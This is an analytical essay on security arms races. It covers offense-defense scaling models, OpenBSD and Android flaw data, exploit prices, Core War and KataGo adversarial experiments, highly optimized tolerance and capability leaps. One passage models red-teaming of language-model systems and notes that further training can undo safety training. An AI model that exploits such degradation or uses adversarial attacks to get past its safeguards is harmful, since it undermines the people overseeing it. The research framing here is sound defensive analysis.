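When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer zero days. If the defender finds every flaw, even an attacker with twice the resources has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

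In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. The last of these assumptions favors the defender, because the final few flaws in a program are usually the hardest to find. Suppose instead that each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random, whether or not the searcher already knows about it. The defender then needs about 70 units of effort to find half of the 100 flaws, 230 to find 90 and 460 to find 99. If an attacker matches this effort, their supply of zero days still shrinks once each side has found half the flaws, but it never quite reaches zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise report that the basic pattern holds when returns diminish or the two sides' discoveries are related.

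The model's assumption that nobody adds new flaws matters more. If developers keep adding them, defenders approach full coverage only by finding flaws faster than developers add them, as Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although users remain exposed until they have the fix.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether finding and patching flaws was making software noticeably better. He thought attackers were unlikely ever to have found the particular flaws that defenders fix. The model supports his doubt when defenders have made little effort, since a defender who has found 10 of 100 flaws has cut the attacker's haul by only 10%. The doubt weakens as defenders find a larger share of the flaws.

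Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its troops evenly along a border, while the attacker concentrates its troops. Suppose there are ten possible crossing points, and only one unit of troops fits at each. The attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at any point. If each army has one unit, 0.8 attacking units get through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, half a unit defends every point and no attackers get through.

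According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern: a fully defended opening is closed to the attacker, the defender can afford to defend every opening fully, a defender who spends less leaves some openings weak, and the attack succeeds only if it gets through somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and firing too many makes them get in each other's way. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 80% of the time, an average of two missiles in ten get through, or twenty in a hundred, so more get through as both sides build more.

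Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they may help attackers at first. But if attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and also concluded that AI has no single effect on the balance.

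### Can defenders run out of attacks to stop?

Richard Socher, an AI entrepreneur, is more confident. In *AI Safety Paradox*, he argues that any system has a large but finite number of attack routes, and that a defender with budget B can close B/c of them if each costs c to find and fix. With £1 million and 40,000 routes to close, a defender could close a quarter of them at £100 each, or all of them at £25 each. Socher expects cheap machine intelligence to lower c until defenders can afford to close every route. The attacker may pay less per route than the defender, but this gives it no advantage once every route is closed.

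Socher says that the argument fails if the number of routes is infinite, or if costs fall for attackers but not for defenders. The second problem seems likely in some fields. A computer might design a vaccine for almost nothing, but someone still has to manufacture it and vaccinate people. Socher's estimate that about 40,000 viruses could viably attack the human body comes from an AI agent's analysis, which is weak evidence for a claim about every possible pathogen. Even a finite list of routes grows whenever someone adds a feature. And defenders can't close every route at once, even with cheap search, so they have to get through the stage at which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect attackers to benefit.

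Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out what it would take for repairs to cover everything. They had in mind systems built on language models, where an attack may be nothing more than a cleverly worded request. They assume that testing has at least some fixed chance ε of finding each remaining attack in every round, that developers fix whatever testing finds, and that the fixes last. If there are N attacks at the start, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

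N(1 − ε)^t

This shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually stops every attack on a finite list. To be 99% sure it has finished, it needs at most ln(100N)/ε rounds. With a 5% chance of finding each attack per round, that is 231 rounds for 1,000 attacks and 369 for a million. If the chance drops to 1%, the limit for 1,000 attacks rises to 1,152. The length of the list seems to matter much less than how hard the attacks are to find. However, keeping the chance at 5% takes far more testing per round for a million attacks than for a thousand.

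In their model, the defender also finishes much sooner by fixing whole classes of attack. Suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and each round of testing picks one attack at random. If each fix stops only the attack that testing found, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to stop all 1,000. If each fix stops the whole family, the defender needs about 225. This speedup depends on testing reaching every family, since a large family that testers rarely encounter can stay open for a long time. If fixes work on a family only half the time, the expected wait can double, but the defender still finishes.

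Testing can become less effective each round and still be sure to find a particular attack eventually, for example if the chances of finding it are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if the chances fall faster, such as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% probability that testing never finds it. A team that keeps cutting back its testing may therefore never find some attacks.

The guarantee is weaker when the list of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when a language model can handle ever longer conversations. Defenders still fix each one eventually, but there may always be another they haven't fixed. Fixes to language models can also stop working. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a model's safety training.

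A defender may not need complete coverage to stop attacks. In the second half of the paper, Majumdar and Chavan describe a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. The defender chooses how quickly it finds flaws, m, and how quickly it repairs the damage after a break-in, μ. The attacker then decides how hard to search. It gives up entirely if

mμ ≥ vr/c

Here v is what a working attack earns per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's searching is, and c is what a unit of searching costs. Suppose vr/c is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles m, that falls to 29%, and if it doubles μ as well, the attacker stops trying. Quick repairs discourage attacks because they leave the attacker less time to profit. But deterrence can cost the defender more than the break-ins would, and then the defender is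 better off tolerating some of them.

### Did OpenBSD get safer with age?

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined whether that effort had reduced the rate of security flaws. They chose OpenBSD because if even its developers had not succeeded, less careful developers probably hadn't either. They combined the project's own security page with four public databases, then searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. This gave them 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005.

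Of these, 87 were already in the version that Ozment and Schechter started with. They called these flaws foundational and studied them separately, as a group to which no new flaws could be added. People reported 58 foundational flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. A statistical model that fitted the data suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the foundational flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered. The process was slow, however, taking at least 2.6 years to uncover half of the foundational flaws.

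Old flaws mattered so much partly because at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first version. Newer code was not clearly better. The release with the most reported flaws per line came six months after the first version, and it had added security software that may have attracted extra scrutiny.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If fewer people were searching OpenBSD's old code by 2005, reports would have fallen even if the flaws were still there. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which gives this concern some support. On the other hand, counting flaws understates OpenBSD's progress, because its developers had also added protections that make the remaining flaws less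 damaging, such as placing data at random locations in memory.

Rescorla had looked for a similar decline in four other operating systems and found one only in RedHat 6.2, where other factors might explain it, but his database was less reliable about when flaws had first appeared. Later work supports Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. It concludes that both programs became more secure, although their developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Its data end well before the large batch of Firefox fixes in 2026, which will show how much earlier searches had missed.

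### Removing a whole class of flaw

Google has tried to stop adding memory-safety flaws to Android, its operating system for phones. Such a flaw lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers can often use this to take control. The programming languages C and C++ make these mistakes easy, while Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program can run. Google's developers began writing much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, but left most of the old code in place.

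In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google put the share at 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The yearly number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, which a rise in other kinds of flaws would not explain. Google's November 2025 post *Rust in Android* reported one memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which developers caught before release. Google's C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines.

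These are Google's own figures, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, though that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Google's developers didn't have to rewrite all of Android, because once they were adding fewer new flaws, routine fixes began to reduce the total. Rust doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake, such as letting the wrong person open a file.

The price of a working attack is another measure of how hard a system is to attack. Before he studied OpenBSD, Schechter proposed markets in undiscovered flaws, arguing that the price would roughly reflect the labour needed to find one. In 2015, Zerodium, a company that bought attacks for resale to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2019 it was offering $2 million for an attack that didn't require the owner to tap anything. In 2024 Crowdfense, another broker, advertised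 $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones.

These prices suggest that phones have become harder to break into. But they are advertised prices for attacks that aren't quite alike, and they can rise because more governments want to spy on phones, even if breaking in is no harder. A high price also shows that somebody still expects to be able to buy an attack.

### Strong against strangers, weak against specialists

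Core War is a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used it to run an arms race in *Digital Red Queen* (January 2026). They had a language model write and modify warriors, and kept the changes that worked.

The warriors first evolved without an arms race, against one human-written opponent at a time. Of the 294 human-written warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But most of the evolved warriors were specialists, and on average each one beat or tied only 28% of the human-written warriors.

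Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors in rounds, with each new warrior evolved to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They ran this race 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that weren't used in training. The champions beat or tied a growing share of the human-written warriors as the rounds went on, which shows that pressure from a changing set of opponents had also made them stronger against unfamiliar ones. One of the best champions beat or tied about 85% of the human-written warriors.

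Training against older opponents also reduced cycling, which can keep an arms race from making progress. When each warrior trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cases in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. But the champions became more general even when they trained against only the latest one. Each round started from copies of all the earlier champions, so useful tricks could survive in the code after the opponents that prompted them were gone.

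Experiments with the board game Go were less encouraging. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human, but researchers had trained an adversary, a program built to exploit its mistakes, that reliably beat it. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured the ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the trap, training it over many rounds against new adversaries, and changing the design of its neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trap, so the defenders had blocked only particular versions of a type of attack they already knew about.

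The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. The evolved champions in Core War faced unfamiliar human-written warriors that nobody had designed to beat them, while the Go adversaries trained against KataGo, the program they were going to play. Core War also had specialists, which did well against fixed targets. The Core War result is somewhat reassuring for a defender facing criminals who try the same attack on everyone, but a spy agency that has studied the defender's systems for a year is more like the Go adversaries.

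### Which hardening lasts

The most durable way to harden a system is to remove something the attacker needs, for example by switching off a service. Code written in a language that prevents memory errors needs no patches for them, as long as nobody adds a component in one that doesn't. But removing one class of attack doesn't protect against the others.

Individual repairs can also last, as OpenBSD's old code suggests, but only if developers keep them and don't add new flaws just as fast. This is easier with software that rarely changes. For software that changes every week, adding fewer new flaws probably helps more than hiring another team to find old ones.

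Training a system to recognise attacks is a less durable defence. It can work against familiar methods, but an attacker who can test the defended system may find a variation that gets through, as happened with KataGo. Hardening that only makes attacks expensive lasts until they become cheap again. A phone that costs $5 million to break into is safe from most thieves today, but a tool that cuts the cost to $5,000 would expose it even if its code stayed the same.

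## Why a hardened system can still be fragile

The argument's third premise is that defenders harden a system against attacks they have already met, and that doing so leaves them few resources for unfamiliar ones. If that is right, a system can get harder to break into every year while the damage an unfamiliar attack would do keeps growing. Testing the premise requires distinguishing three properties that people often confuse.

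An online shop can be robust, resilient and fragile at the same time. It is robust to floods of up to a million junk requests a second if customers can still buy things during them. It is resilient if, after criminals lock its files, it restores them from backups and reopens the next morning. It is fragile if a flood of 1.1 million requests a second, only a tenth more than it prepared for, crashes the site and scrambles a month of orders.

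### The well-planned forest

A theory called highly optimized tolerance explains why robustness and fragility so often occur together. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates it with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either holding a tree or empty. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and wants to keep as many trees as possible standing. Firebreaks, which are lines of empty squares, stop a fire but take up room that could hold trees. So the forester puts them close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare.

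This works very well. After a typical spark, trees still fill more than 90% of the grid. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch. And if sparks start landing evenly across the whole forest, large fires become more likely than small ones, because most of the trees stand in the large patches that the forester hardly protected. A forest planted at random at that density burns equally badly wherever the sparks land.

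Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not represent any specific system, including real forests. They do see the same pattern in computer networks, which keep working when a router is lost but are extremely sensitive to bugs in the network software.

### Sixteen units of protection

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a version that does without the map. In its simplest form, attacks of kind i come pᵢ times a year, the defender buys rᵢ units of protection against them, and each attack costs 1/rᵢ. The yearly loss is the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ over all the kinds. With a budget of R units, the loss is smallest when

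rᵢ = R√pᵢ / (√p₁ + √p₂ + √p₃ + …)

so the defender should divide the budget in proportion to the square roots of the frequencies.

Suppose deceptive emails come 100 times a year, stolen passwords 25 times and tampered software updates once, and the budget is 16 units of protection. The square roots of these frequencies are 10, 5 and 1. They add up to 16, so they are also the number of units to buy against each attack. The yearly loss is then 100/10 + 25/5 + 1/1 = 16. Now suppose tampered updates become as common as deceptive emails.

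| Defence | Protection against emails, passwords, updates | Yearly loss with 1 tampered update | Yearly loss with 100 tampered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to past attacks | 10, 5, 1 | 16 | 115 |
| Equal split | 5.3 each | 23.6 | 42.2 |
| Retuned after the change | 6.4, 3.2, 6.4 | 23.6 | 39.1 |

Before the change, tuning reduced the defender's losses by 7.6 a year compared with an equal split. After it, the tuned defence lost 72.8 a year more than the equal split, enough in one year to cancel more than nine years of savings. Both results came from the defender's decision to move 4.3 units from tampered updates, relative to an equal split, to attacks that were more frequent before the change.

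In this example, the tuned defender's loss grows more than in proportion to the number of attacks. The total rises from 126 to 225, a factor of 1.8. The loss under an equal split grows by the same factor, but the tuned defender's loss grows by a factor of 7.2. Retuning lowers that loss only to 39.1, because there are now more attacks.

Unlike sparks, attackers choose where to strike. Against the tuned defence, one tampered update does ten times as much damage as one deceptive email. If all 126 of the original attacks had been tampered updates, the tuned defender would have lost 126, while the equal split would still have lost only 23.6. Tampered updates must have been rare because they were difficult, so the tuned defence depends on their staying difficult. The equal split protects against tampered updates because the defender knew they existed, but it would do nothing against a fourth kind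 of attack that nobody had thought of.

### Tuning in evolution and in business

Evolution can produce this kind of tuning without a forester. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated 1,000 small forests competing for space. In each generation every forest had two offspring, occasional mutations added or removed a tree, and the best performers survived. Half the forests, called hares, competed on how many trees they had left after a single spark. The others, called tortoises, competed on the average number they had left over every possible spark. Any forest whose surviving trees covered less than 40% of its squares died.

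Both the hares and the tortoises evolved firebreaks in the corner where sparks were common. In the corner where sparks were rare, the hares lost their firebreaks and filled the space with trees, which made them better competitors in ordinary times. They reduced the tortoises to the 50 places that the model reserved for each kind. When a spark hit that corner, the hares fell to their own 50 places and the tortoises spread, but the hares later took over again.

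This is closer to an arms race than the forester's planning is, because competition strips protection from defenders who would otherwise have kept it. But the hares compete with other forests, and the sparks never adapt. The model therefore supports claims about rivalry between defenders, such as companies that undercut each other by saving on security, better than claims about the contest between defenders and attackers.

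Evidence that real systems work this way is mixed. Tuned systems should suffer very large losses far more often than a bell curve would predict, and Manning and colleagues report that their version fits the sizes of wildfires, power cuts and files on the web. But other mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a good fit is weak evidence of tuning. The forest version also doesn't fit records of real forest fires. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved it exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. By their formula, fires above a given size should become about 32 times as rare when that size is multiplied by ten, but real fires become only about three times as rare.

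A more direct test is to disturb a system and see where it breaks. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) did this with three computer models of how cells control their division, and reported that the fragile mechanisms are ones that drugs in cancer trials target. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gave a mathematical reason to expect trade-offs, showing that large networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs can't be both maximally efficient and maximally tolerant of changes in their connections. The result covers only such networks, and most organisations don't behave so simply.

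Companies that have survived a lot of competition can also be fragile when they change direction. Barnett (2006), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, studied such firms in the history of the US computer industry. Competition had fitted them to their existing market, which made it more dangerous for them to enter a new one with different rivals. Their managers were still especially keen to try, because they took a record of winning as evidence that the firm could adapt.

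Failure rates among Illinois banks also support this. Recent competition made banks less likely to fail, but competition in the distant past tended to make them more likely to fail, as did having faced many different generations of rivals.

These are patterns in historical records, so something other than past competition may explain part of them. The computer firms also chose to move, whereas a defender has no choice when an attacker leaps ahead, and the firms' rivals were trying to win customers rather than steal data. Still, of all the evidence on tuning, this comes closest to showing that success in one contest can be a handicap in the next.

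### When the race uses up the reserves

The other half of the premise concerns slack, which a simulation of the immune system demonstrates most clearly. The immune system relies on two stocks of white blood cells. Naive cells carry random receptors, so together they can respond to infections the body has never met. Memory cells respond quickly to infections it has met. The body keeps the total number of these cells roughly constant, so naive cells dwindle as memory cells accumulate.

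Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, simulated 33,000 such cells facing 36 possible infections, a few common and most rare. They measured an infection's severity by how many germs it produced and how long the germs lasted. In one illustration, a second bout of the same infection was about a sixth as severe as the first.

Over roughly the first 250 infections, the expected severity of the next one fell, even though rare infections were becoming more dangerous. After that, the expected severity began to rise too. By the 400th infection, the naive cells had almost run out, and a rare infection could be catastrophic. The decline comes entirely from successful adaptation within a fixed total number of cells, since no cell in the model wears out or becomes less effective.

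The first 250 infections are the worrying part for a defender, because average losses fell steadily while the reserves were disappearing. But the result depends on the fixed total, and a company can hire more people. Contest theory predicts how much each side will lose to a rivalry, but what each side has left depends on how much it had to begin with.

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij makes a related claim about animals. In his escalation hypothesis, he argues that enemies drive each other to evolve weapons and armour that require more and more resources, and he predicts that less heavily armed species are more likely to survive a mass extinction. Thick shells and venom take energy to produce, so a heavily armed species may fare worse when the food supply collapses. The fruit flies that Kraaijeveld and Godfray bred for resistance to wasps fit this idea, since their larvae did worse than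 ordinary ones when food was short.

Vermeij's hypothesis is plausible but does not yet have much support. Studies comparing mollusc shells did not find that better-armed species were more likely to disappear in mass extinctions. In Florida, shells have become better defended over the past few million years, and one tentative explanation is that lightly armoured species died out more often, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for mass extinctions. Shells may be the wrong thing to measure, because a fast metabolism also uses energy and is hard to infer from a fossil.

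Many companies lack slack, but the race may not be the reason. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone suggest that such companies invest little because they expect attackers to ignore them. If so, they are unprepared because they never really joined the race. The premise that the race uses up slack better describes a company with a large security team that spends every working hour on this week's alerts, and there is much less evidence on how common such companies are.

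### Defences that nobody uses

The more attacks one layer of defence stops, the fewer reach the layers behind it. Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks a year and its outer filter stops 99% of them, so ten reach the inner defences. If the inner defences stop working without anyone noticing, an attack will reveal the fault in about five weeks. If a better filter stops 99.9%, only one attack a year gets that far, and the fault can stay hidden for about a year.

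Schrom and colleagues argue that natural selection also puts less pressure on a defence when other defences make it less necessary. They add that elaborate layered defences can evolve without being any better in the long run than simple ones. People, too, can become less careful when they feel safe. Someone who has to confirm each login on a phone may choose a weaker password, and a successful vaccination campaign can lead people to skip their boosters. Companies often cut security budgets after a quiet period. Equifax, an American credit-reporting firm, invested heavily in security only after a 2017 breach exposed information on 147 million people.

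These examples make decay plausible, but they don't measure how fast it happens. An arms race can also prevent decay, because constant attack keeps the defences it tests in working order. The defences at risk are those against methods that attackers have stopped using, like the old virus signatures that an antivirus vendor drops to save space. Drills are a fairly cheap remedy. A company that restores its files from backup every three months will find out if the backups are broken before it needs them.

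### One flaw in every building

Hardening can also make defenders more alike. When a product resists today's attacks well, many companies buy it, so they all share its flaws. Schrom and colleagues note that almost all the world's computers use one of a few operating systems and chip designs.

Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance in any year that a flaw in their main software lets attackers in. If they all use different software and the flaws are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one company is hit, but practically no chance that all ten are. If they all use the same software, there is a 5% chance that all ten are hit and a 95% chance that none is. In both cases, the average number of companies hit is 0.5 a year. A company looking only at its own risk sees no difference, so each is right to choose the shared product if it is slightly better than the alternatives, even though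 the group as a whole then trades frequent small losses for a rare large one.

Installing updates promptly is one of the best defences against known flaws, but in the SolarWinds attack it spread the intruders' code. The intruders broke into the firm that made Orion, a program for managing computer networks. They replaced some of Orion's code while the firm was assembling an update, then restored the original to hide the change. Customers who installed the update also installed the intruders' code, which waited two weeks before it did anything.

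Living cells have a similar weakness. Many gene networks pass their signals through a small, densely connected core. *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* explains that the many paths through the core help the network keep working, but enough damage to the core disrupts the network, and other processes can hijack it. Adding protection can also create a new weak point. *Degeneracy* argues that evolution can still favour a protective part that creates one, provided the problems it prevents are more frequent and harmful than those it allows. Companies install security software for the same reason, although it often has deep access to every machine it protects.

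The evidence is stronger for shared weaknesses than for decay, because real attackers have exploited them. It is less clear that the arms race causes these weaknesses, since companies would standardise on a few products to save money even if nobody attacked them.

### Defences that don't need to know the attack

Some defences work against many kinds of attack. A backup works whatever destroyed the original, and a company can disconnect an infected machine before anyone knows what infected it. Detection can be general too. According to Schrom and colleagues, systems for spotting intruders relied on lists of known attack patterns until 1996, when researchers introduced one modelled on the immune system. It learned how programs on a computer normally behaved and reacted to anything unfamiliar. This approach produces false alarms, because unfamiliar behaviour is often harmless.

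General protection can be worthwhile even if it is much less effective than specialised protection against any one kind of attack. If the defender with 16 units puts them all into general protection that is half as effective per unit but works against every kind of attack, it gets 8 units of protection against each. The loss is then 15.75 in an ordinary year, slightly lower than with the tuned defence, and 28.1 when tampered updates become common, which is far lower. If general protection is only a quarter as effective, the losses are 31.5 and 56.3, so the defender is safer in the bad year but loses much more in all the others. The case for tuning therefore depends on how much weaker general defences are, which must vary a great deal between kinds of system.

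How defenders develop general defences is less certain. Habitats that change over time usually produce generalist species, and constant ones specialists. The Core War programs likewise became better against unfamiliar opponents as they trained against a changing set of them. But the Illinois banks that had faced many different generations of rivals did worse. Perhaps a program can keep everything it has learned, while a bank that adapts to one set of rivals has to undo some of what it learned from the last.

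Rich and experienced defenders may also adapt faster. In the worked example, the tuned defence loses 72.8 more than the equal split if retuning takes a year, but only 6.1 more if retuning takes a month. That is less than the 7.6 it saves in one ordinary year, so for a defender that quick, tuning is sensible and the fragility hardly matters.

Murphy and Stone think some large technology companies can respond in time. They have the staff and money to change their defences quickly, they run their own research, and many treat even their internal systems as untrustworthy. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version came out.

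*Why are some organizations more competitive than others?* (Barnett and McKendrick, 2004) partly supports the objection. In the study, exposure to competition made hard disk drive manufacturers more likely to survive and stronger as competitors. But the large manufacturers, which led the technology race, gained less strength from competing than the small ones did. Similarly, Microsoft's size and technical leadership did not stop hackers linked to the Chinese government from breaking into its systems in 2023. A US government review partly blamed the company's inadequate security culture.

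This objection narrows the premise but does not refute it. Hardening makes a defender fragile when the defender is slow to change and its protection is specialised. A defender with good backups and people free to respond can tailor its protection closely to current attacks with little risk.

### What caution costs in ordinary years

Newman and colleagues replaced the forester who maximises the average harvest with one who particularly dislikes large losses and so accepts more small fires to avoid a huge one. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average share of the forest left standing fell from 90.4% to 90.0% for a cautious forester and 88.8% for a very cautious one, but fires that destroyed the entire forest became impossible.

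That is a small increase in losses for the protection it gives, but they warn that the increase can be larger in other models, including the one behind the worked example. There, the equal split raises ordinary losses by almost half, from 16 to 23.6.

Holding back a small reserve adds less to ordinary losses. Suppose the defender tunes 14 units to past attacks and keeps 2 free. Ordinary losses rise from 16 to 18.3 a year. When tampered updates become common, the defender assigns both spare units to them and loses 51.9 a year instead of 115. A defender with no reserve could do equally well by moving 2 units away from deceptive emails, but only if it moved them just as fast. A reserve is useful because nobody has to take it off another job first. In practice, it might be two engineers without a full schedule, who will seem unnecessary in every year without a surprise.

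Diversity also has ongoing drawbacks. A company that uses two operating systems needs people who understand both, and must install updates for both. It may also suffer more small break-ins, because a flaw in either system lets an attacker into part of its network, although neither flaw exposes all of it. Some diversity takes almost no extra effort. Most computers now place programs at random locations in memory, so an attack that depends on finding something at a particular address will often fail.

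Even a small sacrifice can be hard to sustain when competitors don't make it. Zhou and colleagues' tortoises gave up some of their trees to guard against rare sparks. In quiet periods the hares pushed them back to their 50 reserved places, where they stayed until a rare spark struck. A company that keeps spare engineers while its competitors cut theirs may need similar protection. Patient owners might provide it, or a regulator could require every firm to hold a reserve, as banking regulators do with capital.

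## What counts as a sudden leap, and how often one happens

The fourth premise is that attackers sometimes gain more than defenders can match within their normal response time. Such a gain is a capability leap. Whether a gain qualifies depends on how quickly defenders can respond as well as on its size. For example, a tool that opens one lock in ten may be a leap if changing the locks takes years, but a tool that opens every lock in a city is not a leap if every household can change its locks by the evening.

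### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose attack capability grows by g units a year and defenders match each gain t years later. Defence is then always t years behind, so the gap is gt units. If g is 1 and t is 0.5, the gap is half a unit. Defenders can tolerate that gap for decades if g and t stay constant.

Now suppose attackers gain J units overnight. The gap widens to gt + J. Defenders hurry, improving by d units a year, while attackers carry on at their old pace. The extra gap shrinks by d − g units a year, so closing it takes

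J / (d − g)

years. With g = 1, d = 3 and J = 6, that is three years. The normal response takes half a year, so this is a leap. A jump of 0.8 would take less than five months to close and would not count. Any time that passes before defenders notice the jump comes on top.

By this test, the jump of 6 is not a leap for a defender that normally takes four years to respond. Such a defender is already 4 units behind in an ordinary year, so it was in trouble even before the jump.

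The hardest number to know in advance is d, because defenders rarely have to work at full speed.

| Fastest rate at which the defence can improve (d) | Years to close an extra gap of 6 when g = 1 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 12 |
| 1 | never |

If a company's security staff have no slack because ordinary attacks take up all their time, d is barely above g, and losing even one or two people can add years to the recovery.

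The formula also assumes that attackers return to their old pace after the jump. If whatever caused the jump also raises g from 1 to 2, catching up takes the defenders six years instead of three. If it raises g to 3, they never catch up.

### A leap or just acceleration?

The gap can also widen without any jump. Suppose attackers improve by 1 unit a year at first, their pace rises by 1 every year, and defenders still respond after half a year. The gap is 0.9 after one year, 2.9 after five and 5.4 after ten. It grows because attackers get much further in half a year than they used to, even though defenders respond as quickly as before.

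After ten years, the gap caused by acceleration is nearly as wide as the one the jump produced overnight, but it needs a different remedy. The gap after a leap is widest at the start and shrinks if defenders can outpace attackers for a while, so a few spare engineers help a great deal. Acceleration keeps widening the gap until defenders permanently shorten their response time. It also gives more warning, at least to anyone who measures it.

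Infrequent measurements can make acceleration look like a leap. Someone who checked on these attackers only at the start and after ten years would expect 10 units of progress and find 60. A fair test compares new progress with the recent trend, including its acceleration.

It also matters whether the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' capabilities or on their ratio. If attack capability doubles every two years, a defender six months behind faces an attacker 1.2 times as capable as its defences can handle. That ratio stays at 1.2 even as the difference grows. With the same six-month lag, the ratio rises to 2 if the doubling time falls to six months, and to 4 if it falls to three.

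### Where leaps come from

Some leaps come from a new kind of attack. Existing defences do little against it and nobody has practised a response, so defenders improve slowly at first.

In other cases, a known attack suddenly becomes much cheaper. If breaking into a company costs £100,000 in skilled work, thieves will try it only where they expect to gain more than that. If the cost falls to £100, almost every company is worth attacking. Defenders already know what the attack is, but far more of them have to deal with it at once.

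Attackers can also build up a capability in secret. Suppose they seem to improve by 1 unit a year but really improve by 3. After three years they are 6 units further ahead than defenders expect. When they use the hidden capability, defenders experience the same jump of 6 as before, even though the attackers improved steadily.

Finally, progress can build up behind a bottleneck and take effect all at once when the bottleneck is removed. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop for the first time, at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first plane was only about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so even with enough range it would hardly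 have broken the trend.

Grace finds the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. The missile coasted for most of its flight, so it had to start out far faster than any plane of the time to reach another continent. Someone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the jump. Leaps of this kind are therefore the easiest to foresee, if someone tracks the capability improving behind the bottleneck.

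### When the defender leaps

A leap by the defender usually does less harm, because attackers can look for another target. It also takes effect more slowly, because it protects only the places where someone has installed it, while an attacker's leap works the first time it hits one weak target. Attackers who expect the new defense may hurry to strike places that don't have it yet.

Between armed states, a leap in defence can be dangerous. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation. Its rivals might build more missiles, or strike before its defences were ready. This problem seldom arises in computer security, because a company that improves its backups doesn't threaten anyone.

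### Influenza's small steps and large ones

Influenza viruses change in both small steps and large ones. The small steps, called antigenic drift, occur because antibodies from past infections and vaccines favour viruses whose surface proteins have changed a little. Manufacturers respond by updating the vaccine for each season. Researchers can measure drift by comparing how far they can dilute a sample of antibodies before it stops working on each strain. Each halving of the maximum dilution from the old strain to the new one counts as one antigenic unit. *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution* reports that the H3N2 type has changed more by this measure than the other common types.

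The large steps in influenza's evolution are called antigenic shift. The virus carries its genes in separate segments, so two strains that infect the same cell, perhaps in a pig, can exchange segments. *Low effectiveness of influenza vaccines vis-à-vis mechanism of protection by vaccines* explains that this may produce a new type to which people have no immunity.

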